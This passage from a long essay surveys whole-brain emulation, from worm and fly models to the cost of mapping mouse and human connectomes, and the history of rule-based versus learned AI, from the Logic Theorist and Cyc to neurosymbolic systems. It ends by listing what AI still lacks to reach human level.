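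Experiments on the worm suggest that these omissions matter. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also influence one another outside synapses. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use as signals, and as of 2025 no simulation of the worm included them.

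Researchers can measure many of the missing quantities in single cells, but not in every cell of a brain. The most precise method, which puts an electrode on a cell, works on one or a few neurons at a time. In the worm, it also requires immobilising and dissecting the animal.

### Does anyone need to know the neural code?

The science journalist Horgan objects in *Artificial brains are imminent not* that scientists don't know how the brain encodes information. He argues that a computer uses a single, fixed machine code, but brains may use many codes that keep changing in response to experience.

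One reply to Horgan's objection is that an emulator wouldn't need to understand the neurons' code. If a model gets every neuron's behaviour right, it will reproduce whatever code the neurons use, just as you can copy a letter in a language you don't know. But you do have to know which details to copy. If the exact timing of nerve impulses carries information, for example, a model of average firing rates will lose it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details are necessary, so the objection still has some force.

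A more practical reply is that researchers can estimate the missing numbers by fitting the model to data. They record neurons in a living animal, adjust the model until it produces the same activity, and then test it on recordings they had set aside.

Fitting can sometimes work even without recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from connectomes and tuned the unknown parameters by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons showed several properties that experimenters had already found in real flies, such as a preference for motion in one direction. This is good evidence that wiring can greatly narrow the range of the unknown parameters. But the team had to know what the circuit was for, which is much easier for motion detection than for most of the human cortex.

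Fitting a model to a whole brain would take far more data than anyone has. Nobody has recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. The same methods can't reach the rest because light scatters too much in deeper tissue.

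Simeon and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how much data might be needed. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, at roughly 0.7 seconds per step. Extrapolating from how the error fell with more data suggests that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Each worm has only 302 neurons. A model that also used the wiring between them might need less data.

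Different combinations of parameters can also produce the same activity, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model has the right mechanism. Switching individual neurons on or off helps to tell such models apart. A fly brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. Using the connectome to select those pairs would leave about two million to test, but this assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and the worm results are a reason to doubt that.

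Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole human brain in this way. They propose to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then apply those rules to a map of a larger brain. This might work, but finding the rules would be a scientific discovery, and the need for that discovery is the main reason to doubt that only engineering remains.

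### Worms and flies on a computer

Scientists mapped the worm's connectome forty years ago, but no one has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can do basic crawling. The project had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the proteins that let current into and out of a cell, and had to use values from other species for others. In 2024 another team released BAAIWorm, which models 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body that senses its surroundings. It reproduces the zigzag path of a worm following a chemical trail. However, the team checked its cell models against recordings from only five neurons, and the virtual worm doesn't learn, sleep or search for food as a real worm does.

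The best-known fly model is much simpler. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire connectome and gave over 127,000 neurons identical properties. Each neuron has a voltage V that rises with its input I and otherwise leaks back to a resting level V₀:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is w·sⱼ·Aᵢⱼ, where sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The team adjusted only w, which has the same value throughout the brain. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons caused a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) to fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

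The model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and the grooming of antennae, which is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number. This figure comes from the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, of which Shiu is also an author, but many of the tests compared the model with real flies. The model has no neuropeptides, no learning and no spontaneous activity, so its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. Much of its success is probably also due to the choice of animal. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring largely determines what they do, while learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex.

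In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected this model to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's claim to the first embodied whole-brain emulation "that produces multiple behaviors". The virtual fly walks, grooms itself and feeds.

DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how a virtual fly's brain is connected to its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as contact with food into currents in particular sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of these control turning, one sets forward speed, and another extends the proboscis. The FlyWire map does not include the ventral nerve cord, which contains a fly's leg circuits, so something other than the copied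 brain must convert commands such as "faster" or "left" into movements of the six legs.

Eon therefore showed that signals passing through a copied wiring diagram can select among several behaviours, which is more than earlier models did. It did not show that the virtual fly behaves like the fly whose brain FlyWire scanned, or like any real fly over a long period. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon hadn't released the part that connects brain and body, so outsiders couldn't check it. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but in Vedomosti's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026), the neurobiologist Vladimir Arkhipov notes that the virtual fly's neurons are simplified and that a mouse's behaviour is far more complex than a fly's.

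The release of MaleCNS that September prompted many amateur projects. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used GPT-6 Astra to put a simulated fly into *Minecraft* in two days, and others connected the map to *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, but that program could have learned the task with almost any network underneath.

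### Simulations the size of a brain

Other researchers have simulated networks as large as a mammal's brain, using little data about any actual brain. In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer. One second of the network's activity took 40 minutes to simulate. The network had about 2% as many neurons as a human brain, and the team connected them at random because it was testing its software. The simulation therefore doesn't support the conclusion in TechRadar's *When will Singularity happen* that "the human brain can already be simulated".

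Lu and colleagues have since simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from brain scans and tuned the model to match functional MRI. Because those scans average over so many cells, a vast number of different networks would fit them equally well.

The Human Brain Project had the most ambitious aims. The European Union launched it in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, and its founders hoped to simulate a whole human brain. Henry Markram, its first leader, had said in 2009 that this could be done within a decade. After hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its narrow focus and management in a 2014 open letter, the project shifted towards building tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced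 a detailed brain atlas, brain-inspired computers and a shared research platform, but it had not simulated a human brain.

Markram's earlier Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, shows part of the difficulty. Its most recent large model contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses of rat cortex, and its cells are far more realistic than those in the K computer simulation. But the team had no connectome, so its software placed synapses where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed enough to match measured densities. The resulting model can be useful for research, but it isn't an emulation, because it is a statistically plausible piece of cortex rather than a copy of any particular rat's.

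### From fly to human

The data volumes in the table assume images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and two bytes per point. The mouse's synapse count assumes that its whole brain is as densely connected as the MICrONS sample, so it is only a rough guide.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Raw image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | about 5,000 | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) |
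| Fruit fly | 140,000 | over 50 million | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 200 billion | 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

The difficulty of scanning a brain grows faster than its number of neurons. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but scanning its brain requires over 12,000 times as much image data because its neurons are larger and its brain takes up far more space.

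The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that a mouse connectome would still cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, or $100–300 per neuron for proofreading alone. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

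These estimates may already be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software has brought the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging, at least for volumes of around a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall to around half a billion dollars. At current speeds, imaging a human brain within a decade would still take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

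Running the models is a smaller obstacle. A simple real-time model of a mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern AI chip can supply, but it would also need 1–2 terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds.

### How much innovation is left?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that researchers could faithfully capture the brains of small animals, those with under a million neurons, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation "a matter of when, not if" and says it is likely a few decades away. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could speed it up considerably.

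Scanning a brain and tracing its neurons mostly require faster, cheaper machines, and advocates are right to call this engineering. Predicting how cells behave from their structure and finding the rules by which a brain's connections change require discoveries, and nobody can predict when those will come. It is also unclear how researchers would check a human emulation, since they can't record the activity of most of the neurons it is supposed to match.

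People who build AI without copying a brain avoid nearly all of these problems. They can choose a learning rule that suits their computers, read and change any number in the network, and find out quickly whether a change helped. People copying a brain have to work out the brain's own learning rules from tissue that is very hard to measure, but they have a working example. An accurate enough copy of a person's brain would have that person's abilities, provided nothing essential lay outside the brain, whereas nobody can be sure that any other design will reach human level.

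On present evidence, brain emulation needs considerably more innovation than AI that doesn't copy a brain, and it will probably arrive later unless progress on that other kind of AI stalls. Tracing neurons has become cheaper largely because of AI software, so better conventional AI should bring emulation closer, even if it removes one of the main reasons for wanting emulation.

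## How have top-down and bottom-up approaches to AI fared?

Copying a brain is only one bottom-up route to human-level AI. Since the 1950s, most AI researchers have instead worked top-down, by writing down knowledge and rules of reasoning, or bottom-up, by training networks of simple units on examples. Hand-written rules were the main approach for about thirty years and still work very well on problems that people can state exactly. Trained networks have done better at nearly everything else since about 2012, and the most capable systems of 2026 combine a trained network with hand-written tools.

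### Reasoning from written rules

A rule-based system stores statements in a formal language and has a procedure, called an inference engine, for deriving new ones. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, ask how such a system could work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It needs rules like these:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
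2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logic, the second rule is ∀x∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y)), which means "for any x and y, if x is a person and x is y's parent, then x loves y". The engine starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. Rules 1 and 2 give "people love their daughters", and combining this with the situation gives "this person loves this girl". After about half a dozen more steps, the engine reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must be false and the person is smiling. Anyone can check each step, which is much harder with a neural network.

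But such rules are only usually true. If an argument depends on a hundred independent rules and each holds 99% of the time, there is only about a 37% chance that all of them hold.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first reasoning programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. They tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had set out to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. They submitted a short article to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, but the journal rejected it.

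Imitating human reasoning was not the best method even for logic. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb that imitated how people look for proofs. Within a few years, a logician had written a program that instead followed a systematic procedure, and it proved all 52 theorems and many more in minutes.

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed and moved toy blocks in a simulated world. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* explains that it combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with the earlier conversation and general knowledge about the blocks. Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces a dialogue in which Winograd asks for a big red block that has a green cube on top. SHRDLU had to move the cube first, and it could also answer questions about why it had moved things. This was impressive,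 but the simulated world was simple enough for Winograd to write down everything there was to know about the blocks. Nobody could do that for an ordinary kitchen, and he later gave up on the approach.

Expert systems limited the problem more usefully, by covering a single profession. Mycin, which researchers at Stanford began in 1972, had several hundred rules for choosing antibiotics. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never used it routinely. Digital Equipment Corporation used Xcon to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 the system was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

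Despite these results, expert systems spread less than their builders had hoped. Scaruffi (2013), in *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon*, writes that human experts were not keen to help build copies of themselves, and that the copies were not very reliable. The systems were also expensive to maintain. Xcon eventually had more than 10,000 rules, and Digital's staff had to rewrite a large share of them every year as its products changed.

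### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought rule-based systems failed outside their specialty because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down. Textbooks omit much of it because readers already know it. For example, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

Cyc's staff looked for such knowledge in random pieces of text. For example, in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. To work this out, a program must know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then generalised each fact as far as they could while keeping it usually true, for example to "animals have heads". With a single general rule about biological classification, they could tell apart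 10,000 kinds of living things, which would have taken around 100 million rules if done pair by pair.

Exceptions added much of that work back. In an article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, the writer David Auerbach points out that "cats have four legs" needs qualifications for injured cats, possible mutants and the singer Cat Stevens.

*Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years, or roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. According to Auerbach, Lenat once said that Cyc would need 100 million assertions to reason as a person does. At the same price, they would cost about $670 million, which a large AI company could now easily afford, so the price of each rule doesn't explain why Cyc stalled. The bigger problem was that nobody knew how many rules would be enough.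 Lenat expected that, past a certain point, Cyc would start to learn by reading and by running its own experiments (Liu's account, quoted in Tsai's 2025 *Obituary for Cyc*), but Cyc never did.

Cyc also had trouble with speed. A logic that can express anything people say in English is far too slow to reason with, and Lenat's team refused to use a simpler one. Their general theorem prover could in principle answer any question, but over a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. Lenat writes that the team quietly turned it off about ten years before his 2023 paper with Marcus.

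A collection of over 1,100 specialised reasoners made Cyc usable. One stores the answers to chains of location facts in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another applies the quadratic formula. When Cyc was too slow for a new customer, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often used the answer to write another specialised reasoner. This was sensible engineering, but it meant people had to supply the methods of reasoning as well as the facts.

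By 2016 Lenat considered Cyc ready for commercial use, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) reports that other researchers were not very interested, possibly because the system was closed. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram never managed to use Cyc, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he calls it "a magnificent experiment". It is more informative than most failures in AI because Lenat kept to one plan for almost forty years and had enough money to try it properly.

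### The frame problem, and where rules work

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose a robot carries a block across a room. A logical description has to state that the block has moved and that its colour, the other blocks and the door have stayed the same. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, this could take nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them saying that an action leaves a property unchanged.

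Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute found a practical answer for their robot Shakey. In their planning language, STRIPS, a programmer lists what each action changes, and the planner treats everything else as unchanged. This works if the programmer can think of every effect. But a robot that pulls a wagon out of a room also moves whatever is on the wagon, and actions in an ordinary house have far too many such side effects to list. Knowing which ones matter requires the kind of common sense that Lenat's team was trying to write down.

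According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the main weaknesses of symbolic AI are that it is brittle when information is incomplete and slow in complex or open-ended settings. These weaknesses matter much less when people can describe a problem completely. In 1996, a theorem prover at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 1999, NASA briefly let a symbolic planner control its Deep Space 1 probe. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by examining up to 200 million positions per second. Top-down methods have therefore produced superhuman performance, but only in areas with exact rules.

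### Learning by adjusting weights

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (1957) was the best-known early learning network. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. After each example, it adds η(t − y)xᵢ to each weight, where t is the correct answer, y is the output and η is a small step size, so the weights change only when the output is wrong. If some set of weights gets every example right, this procedure will find one.

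Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that no such weights exist for many problems. A simple example is outputting 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- With only one input on, the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the machine outputs 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

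An extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem. One unit can detect "at least one input is on", another can detect "both are on", and the output unit can subtract the second from the first. But nobody had a good way to train the middle layer, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extending perceptrons to several layers would be fruitless. Their proofs were correct, but this guess was badly wrong. Scaruffi writes that their critique "virtually killed the discipline".

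Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, trains all the layers at once. It measures the error E as a smooth quantity and calculates how E would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight w then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, with output y = wx and error E = ½(y − t)², so that ∂E/∂w = (y − t)x. If the input x is 2, the correct answer t is 6 and the weight starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the slope is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. A step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step raises the output to 4.56, and the weight gradually approaches 3, which gives the correct output of 6.

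In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the error only through the later layers. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the error for every weight in one backward pass, which takes only about twice as much computing as running the network forwards. Testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs, so nobody could train a large network that way.

By the 1990s, banks were using networks trained this way to read handwritten cheques. On most harder tasks, methods that relied on human expertise still worked better, and many researchers considered neural networks a dead end.

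### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticised top-down AI on different grounds in the mid-1980s. Robots like Shakey built an internal model of the room and planned with it before moving, which was very slow. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", and that a robot should look at the world instead of maintaining a description of it. He built controllers from layers of simple behaviours that run at the same time. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next wanders about, and a third heads for distant places. Higher layers can override lower ones. His six-legged robot Genghis could climb over rough ground without a map or a central program to coordinate its legs.

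This approach counts as bottom-up, but Brooks's early robots learned very little. People designed each behaviour by hand, and adding behaviours got harder as they began to interfere with one another. His attempt in the 1990s to build a humanoid robot on related principles did not come close to human abilities. The commercial results were better. A company he co-founded has sold tens of millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, and the early models worked largely by simple reactions. Later models map the house, because a robot without a map wastes time cleaning the same places twice. Brooks was right that a robot can do a lot without a central model, but one seems unlikely to reach human level that way.

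### ImageNet and language models

Neural networks won over most of the field in 2012, at an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights, which had an error rate of 15.3%. The next best team used visual features designed by people and got 26.2%. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.6%, lower than the roughly 5% that one researcher got when he tested himself.

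The 2012 network relied mostly on ideas from the 1980s, but the team now had 1.2 million labelled pictures and could train it in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. Tens of thousands of online workers had supplied the labels. People were therefore still providing knowledge, but as answers instead of rules. Answers are much easier to give, because almost anyone can recognise a cat but nobody has managed to write down how they do it.

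Language models don't need the labels, because developers train them to predict the next piece of a text, and the text supplies the correct answer. Current models can answer questions like Lenat's about peanut butter and tables, though nobody wrote a rule about either. They are less predictable than Cyc was. When Lenat and Marcus tried ChatGPT, it answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Newer models rarely make mistakes that crude, but they still make some that a system following explicit rules would not. Still, forty years of writing down common sense by hand produced nothing close to the breadth of what these models can do.

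### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, draws on this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that general methods which can use increasing amounts of computing beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains later level off and the added complexity hinders further progress, while computing keeps getting cheaper. Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

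Games are the best test, because the results are exact and the same company built systems with and without human examples.

| Program | What people supplied besides the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Thousands of hand-tuned features for judging positions | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| AlphaGo (2016) | About 160,000 games between human players | Beat Lee Sedol, a Go champion, 4–1 |
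| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No games or strategy | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | No games or strategy | Beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |

Google DeepMind also ran a nearly controlled experiment. It trained one network on human Go games, and another with the same design on games it played against itself. The first network started out stronger and was always better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which human knowledge helps at first but later limits progress.

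Deep Blue fits his account less well because it depended on years of work by engineers and grandmasters on how to judge a position, as well as on massive search. The self-taught programs relied on human design too, since people gave them the rules and wrote the search procedure, which looks ahead through possible moves much as top-down programs always had. The self-taught programs outperformed those built on hand-written strategy or human examples, but they still needed explicit search.

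The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing plus general methods "keeps winning", but asks which problems the lesson applies to and what to do about the rest. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every one. Running a company or treating a rare disease doesn't allow for so many cheap, scored attempts. Sutton also chose only examples that support his thesis. He could have included spacecraft planning, where engineers still write much of the knowledge by hand.

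Soon after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks objected that people had built a great deal into the winning vision networks. For example, their designers had assumed that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Sutton mentions this assumption but treats it as minor.

It is unclear whether language models support Sutton's lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they learn from text that people wrote, so in one sense they contain more human knowledge than any earlier system. Sutton himself raised this doubt in a 2025 interview, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. If he is right, language models resemble AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. The evidence seems to support his advice against writing how people think into programs, but it gives much less support to the claim that human knowledge doesn't help.

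### Systems that do both

By 2026 the leading systems are hard to classify as top-down or bottom-up. A language model can multiply two large numbers by writing a short program and running it. The network learned how to write the program, but the arithmetic follows exact rules that people built into the computer.

The division of work is clearest in mathematics. *Unifying Ontology Construction and Semantic Alignment for Deterministic Enterprise Reasoning at Scale* (2026) counts two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, among the most striking results of neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit symbols and rules. In AlphaGeometry, a symbolic engine derives everything it can from a diagram. If that isn't enough, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also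 has two equal angles, the model can suggest joining the top corner to the midpoint of the base. The engine can then show that the two halves match, so the angles are equal. The engine could never choose among the infinitely many possible additions by brute force, and the language model's deductions alone would not be reliable.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so the network can try a huge number of proofs, most of them wrong, and learn from those that pass. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean is pure top-down AI, a descendant of the Logic Theorist, and it makes mathematics more like Go by giving each attempt a definite result.

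Robots often have a similar structure. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks* (2025), engineers commonly use a STRIPS-style planner to choose the steps and a learned controller to carry out the movements. But people have to write the planner's symbols for each new setting, so some researchers now use a language model instead, replacing the symbolic part of the system with a learned one.

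### Does AI need explicit symbols?

In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus recalls arguing throughout his career for combining the two traditions. He and Lenat proposed using each tradition to check the other. We should be suspicious if a language model predicts something that no logical argument supports, or if a logic program deduces something that hardly ever occurs in human writing.

*REASON* (2026) reports that neurosymbolic systems consistently beat language models of similar size at complex reasoning, and that small neurosymbolic systems can match much larger models. This is a good argument for using tools, but the comparison partly favours specialists. A system with a purpose-built geometry engine should beat a general model of the same size at geometry, but it can't do most of the other things the general model can.

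A more ambitious version of the argument is about self-improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start with a model whose output is used to train its successor. If the old model produces text with distribution Q and the new one has distribution R, the new one's expected training error is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The first term is fixed, and the second measures how far R is from Q, so the error is lowest when the successor is an exact copy (R = Q). Improvement has to come from some other standard, such as an experiment, a game's rules or a proof checker. They conclude that a self-improving system needs "symbolic model synthesis", or building explicit structures such as programs or equations and testing their consequences.

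They tested part of this on sequences of 0s and 1s produced by simple hidden rules. Three versions of a program each started with eight digits and tried to work out the rule over 14 rounds. By the end, the version that added its own predictions to its evidence correctly predicted 53.8% of the unseen digits, barely better than chance. A version that received one true digit per round, chosen at random, reached 99.0%, and one that requested the digit it was least certain about reached 100%. All three agreed perfectly with their own evidence throughout, so internal consistency did not indicate accuracy.

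This strongly supports outside checking. But it isn't evidence for symbolic methods, because all three versions searched through explicit rules and the first still failed. In another of their experiments, methods that searched a list of candidate rules got up to 74.8% of digits right, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network. But the list contained the true rule, and the network had only 16 digits to learn from. Zenil and his colleagues acknowledge that this network can't stand in for a leading language model.

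They also define model synthesis by what a system does, so a neural network that builds and tests explicit models would count, and they describe leading commercial models of 2026 as neurosymbolic. This broad definition makes the thesis much more plausible but less interesting, because it no longer requires building a separate symbolic part.

One reply to the neurosymbolic case is that learned systems acquire symbolic procedures without help. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers who examined language models' parameters found that intermediate symbolic representations had emerged. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues from behaviour that if a model's written reasoning often leads to the same results as deduction, the written steps may express a similar underlying process. The systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad also support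 this reply, because they wrote their proofs in ordinary language without using Lean.

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) provide some evidence against it in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all 256 forms of the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. With random strings of letters in place of words, it judged all 256 correctly, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. In those cases at least, the written reasoning can't be an accurate account of a valid process. They also tested Euler Net, a network that solves syllogisms from pictures of circles. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% on its usual test to 56% on randomly drawn circles, and repeated retraining raised it to only 97%.

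Their further claim, that no amount of data can close the gap, is weaker. They argue that once a system gets every answer right, it has nothing left to learn from. But this is true only if developers score only the final answer, and they could score the explanation too. A model that sometimes gives bad reasons could also hand the problem to a theorem prover. In practice, it may not matter much whether the logic is inside the network or in a tool.

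### What this means for forecasts

In 2013 Scaruffi complained that AI had seen no conceptual breakthrough since the 1980s and that its recent successes were due to faster computers. He concluded that the singularity was nowhere near. His description was roughly right, but it was a poor reason for pessimism, because the old ideas could still be taken much further. He thought computers had made insignificant progress in handling language since 1970, but within ten years language was one of the things they handled best.

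Kurzweil and Allen both expected the software to depend on major discoveries about the brain or the mind, and their predictions did not hold up much better. Developers relied instead on backpropagation, a few network designs such as the transformer (2017), learning by trial and error, and far more computing. Training GPT-4 took about 40 million times as much computing as training the 2012 ImageNet network. This progress still required some inventions, but they were general methods of learning, and most took only a few pages to describe.

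This makes progress easier to forecast in one respect, since spending on computing is easier to predict than discoveries. But Sutton's explanation depends on computing becoming steadily cheaper, and much of the recent growth in computing has come from higher spending, which can't keep rising at the same rate. If the lesson is right, progress should slow when growth in computing slows, unless researchers find methods that use computing better.

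The history also gives reason not to assume that the leading approach will stay ahead. In 1985 expert systems were making money and neural networks could do very little, so someone judging by results would have chosen the wrong one. Learned networks have far stronger evidence behind them today than expert systems ever had, because they work across many more tasks. But a successful approach can run into a limit that its early results don't reveal, as expert systems did when their builders tried to extend them beyond a single profession.

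## What does AI still lack to be human-level, and does closing the gap take new ideas?

If learned networks have a limit of their own, the best place to look for it is in what they still can't do. The definition of "human-level" as "roughly the full range of intellectual work" is clear enough for discussion but too vague for testing a machine, so each part of that range needs a question that a test can answer.

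| Requirement | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | Does it know what most well-educated adults know about science, history and everyday life? |
| Reasoning | Can it solve a problem unlike any it has practised on? |
| Learning from few examples | Can it pick up a new game with no more practice than a person needs? |
| Long-term memory | Can it summarise a story that somebody showed it last week? |
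| Learning on the job | Is it better at the job after six months than on the first day? |
| Reliability on long tasks | Can it finish a month's project without a person stepping in? |
| Perception | Can it tell which flat pattern folds into a cube? |
| Physical skill | Can it tidy a kitchen it has never seen? |

Researchers disagree about which of these requirements matter. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, cares most about learning. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme as separating depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many tasks it can do). OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which fits none of the rows. Physical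 skill is the most disputed requirement, and a definition based on intellectual work leaves it out.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd disputes claims made on X that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. He argues that they don't meet the most prominent definitions because current AI beats people at some cognitive tasks but is still worse than almost everyone at others.

### A score out of 100

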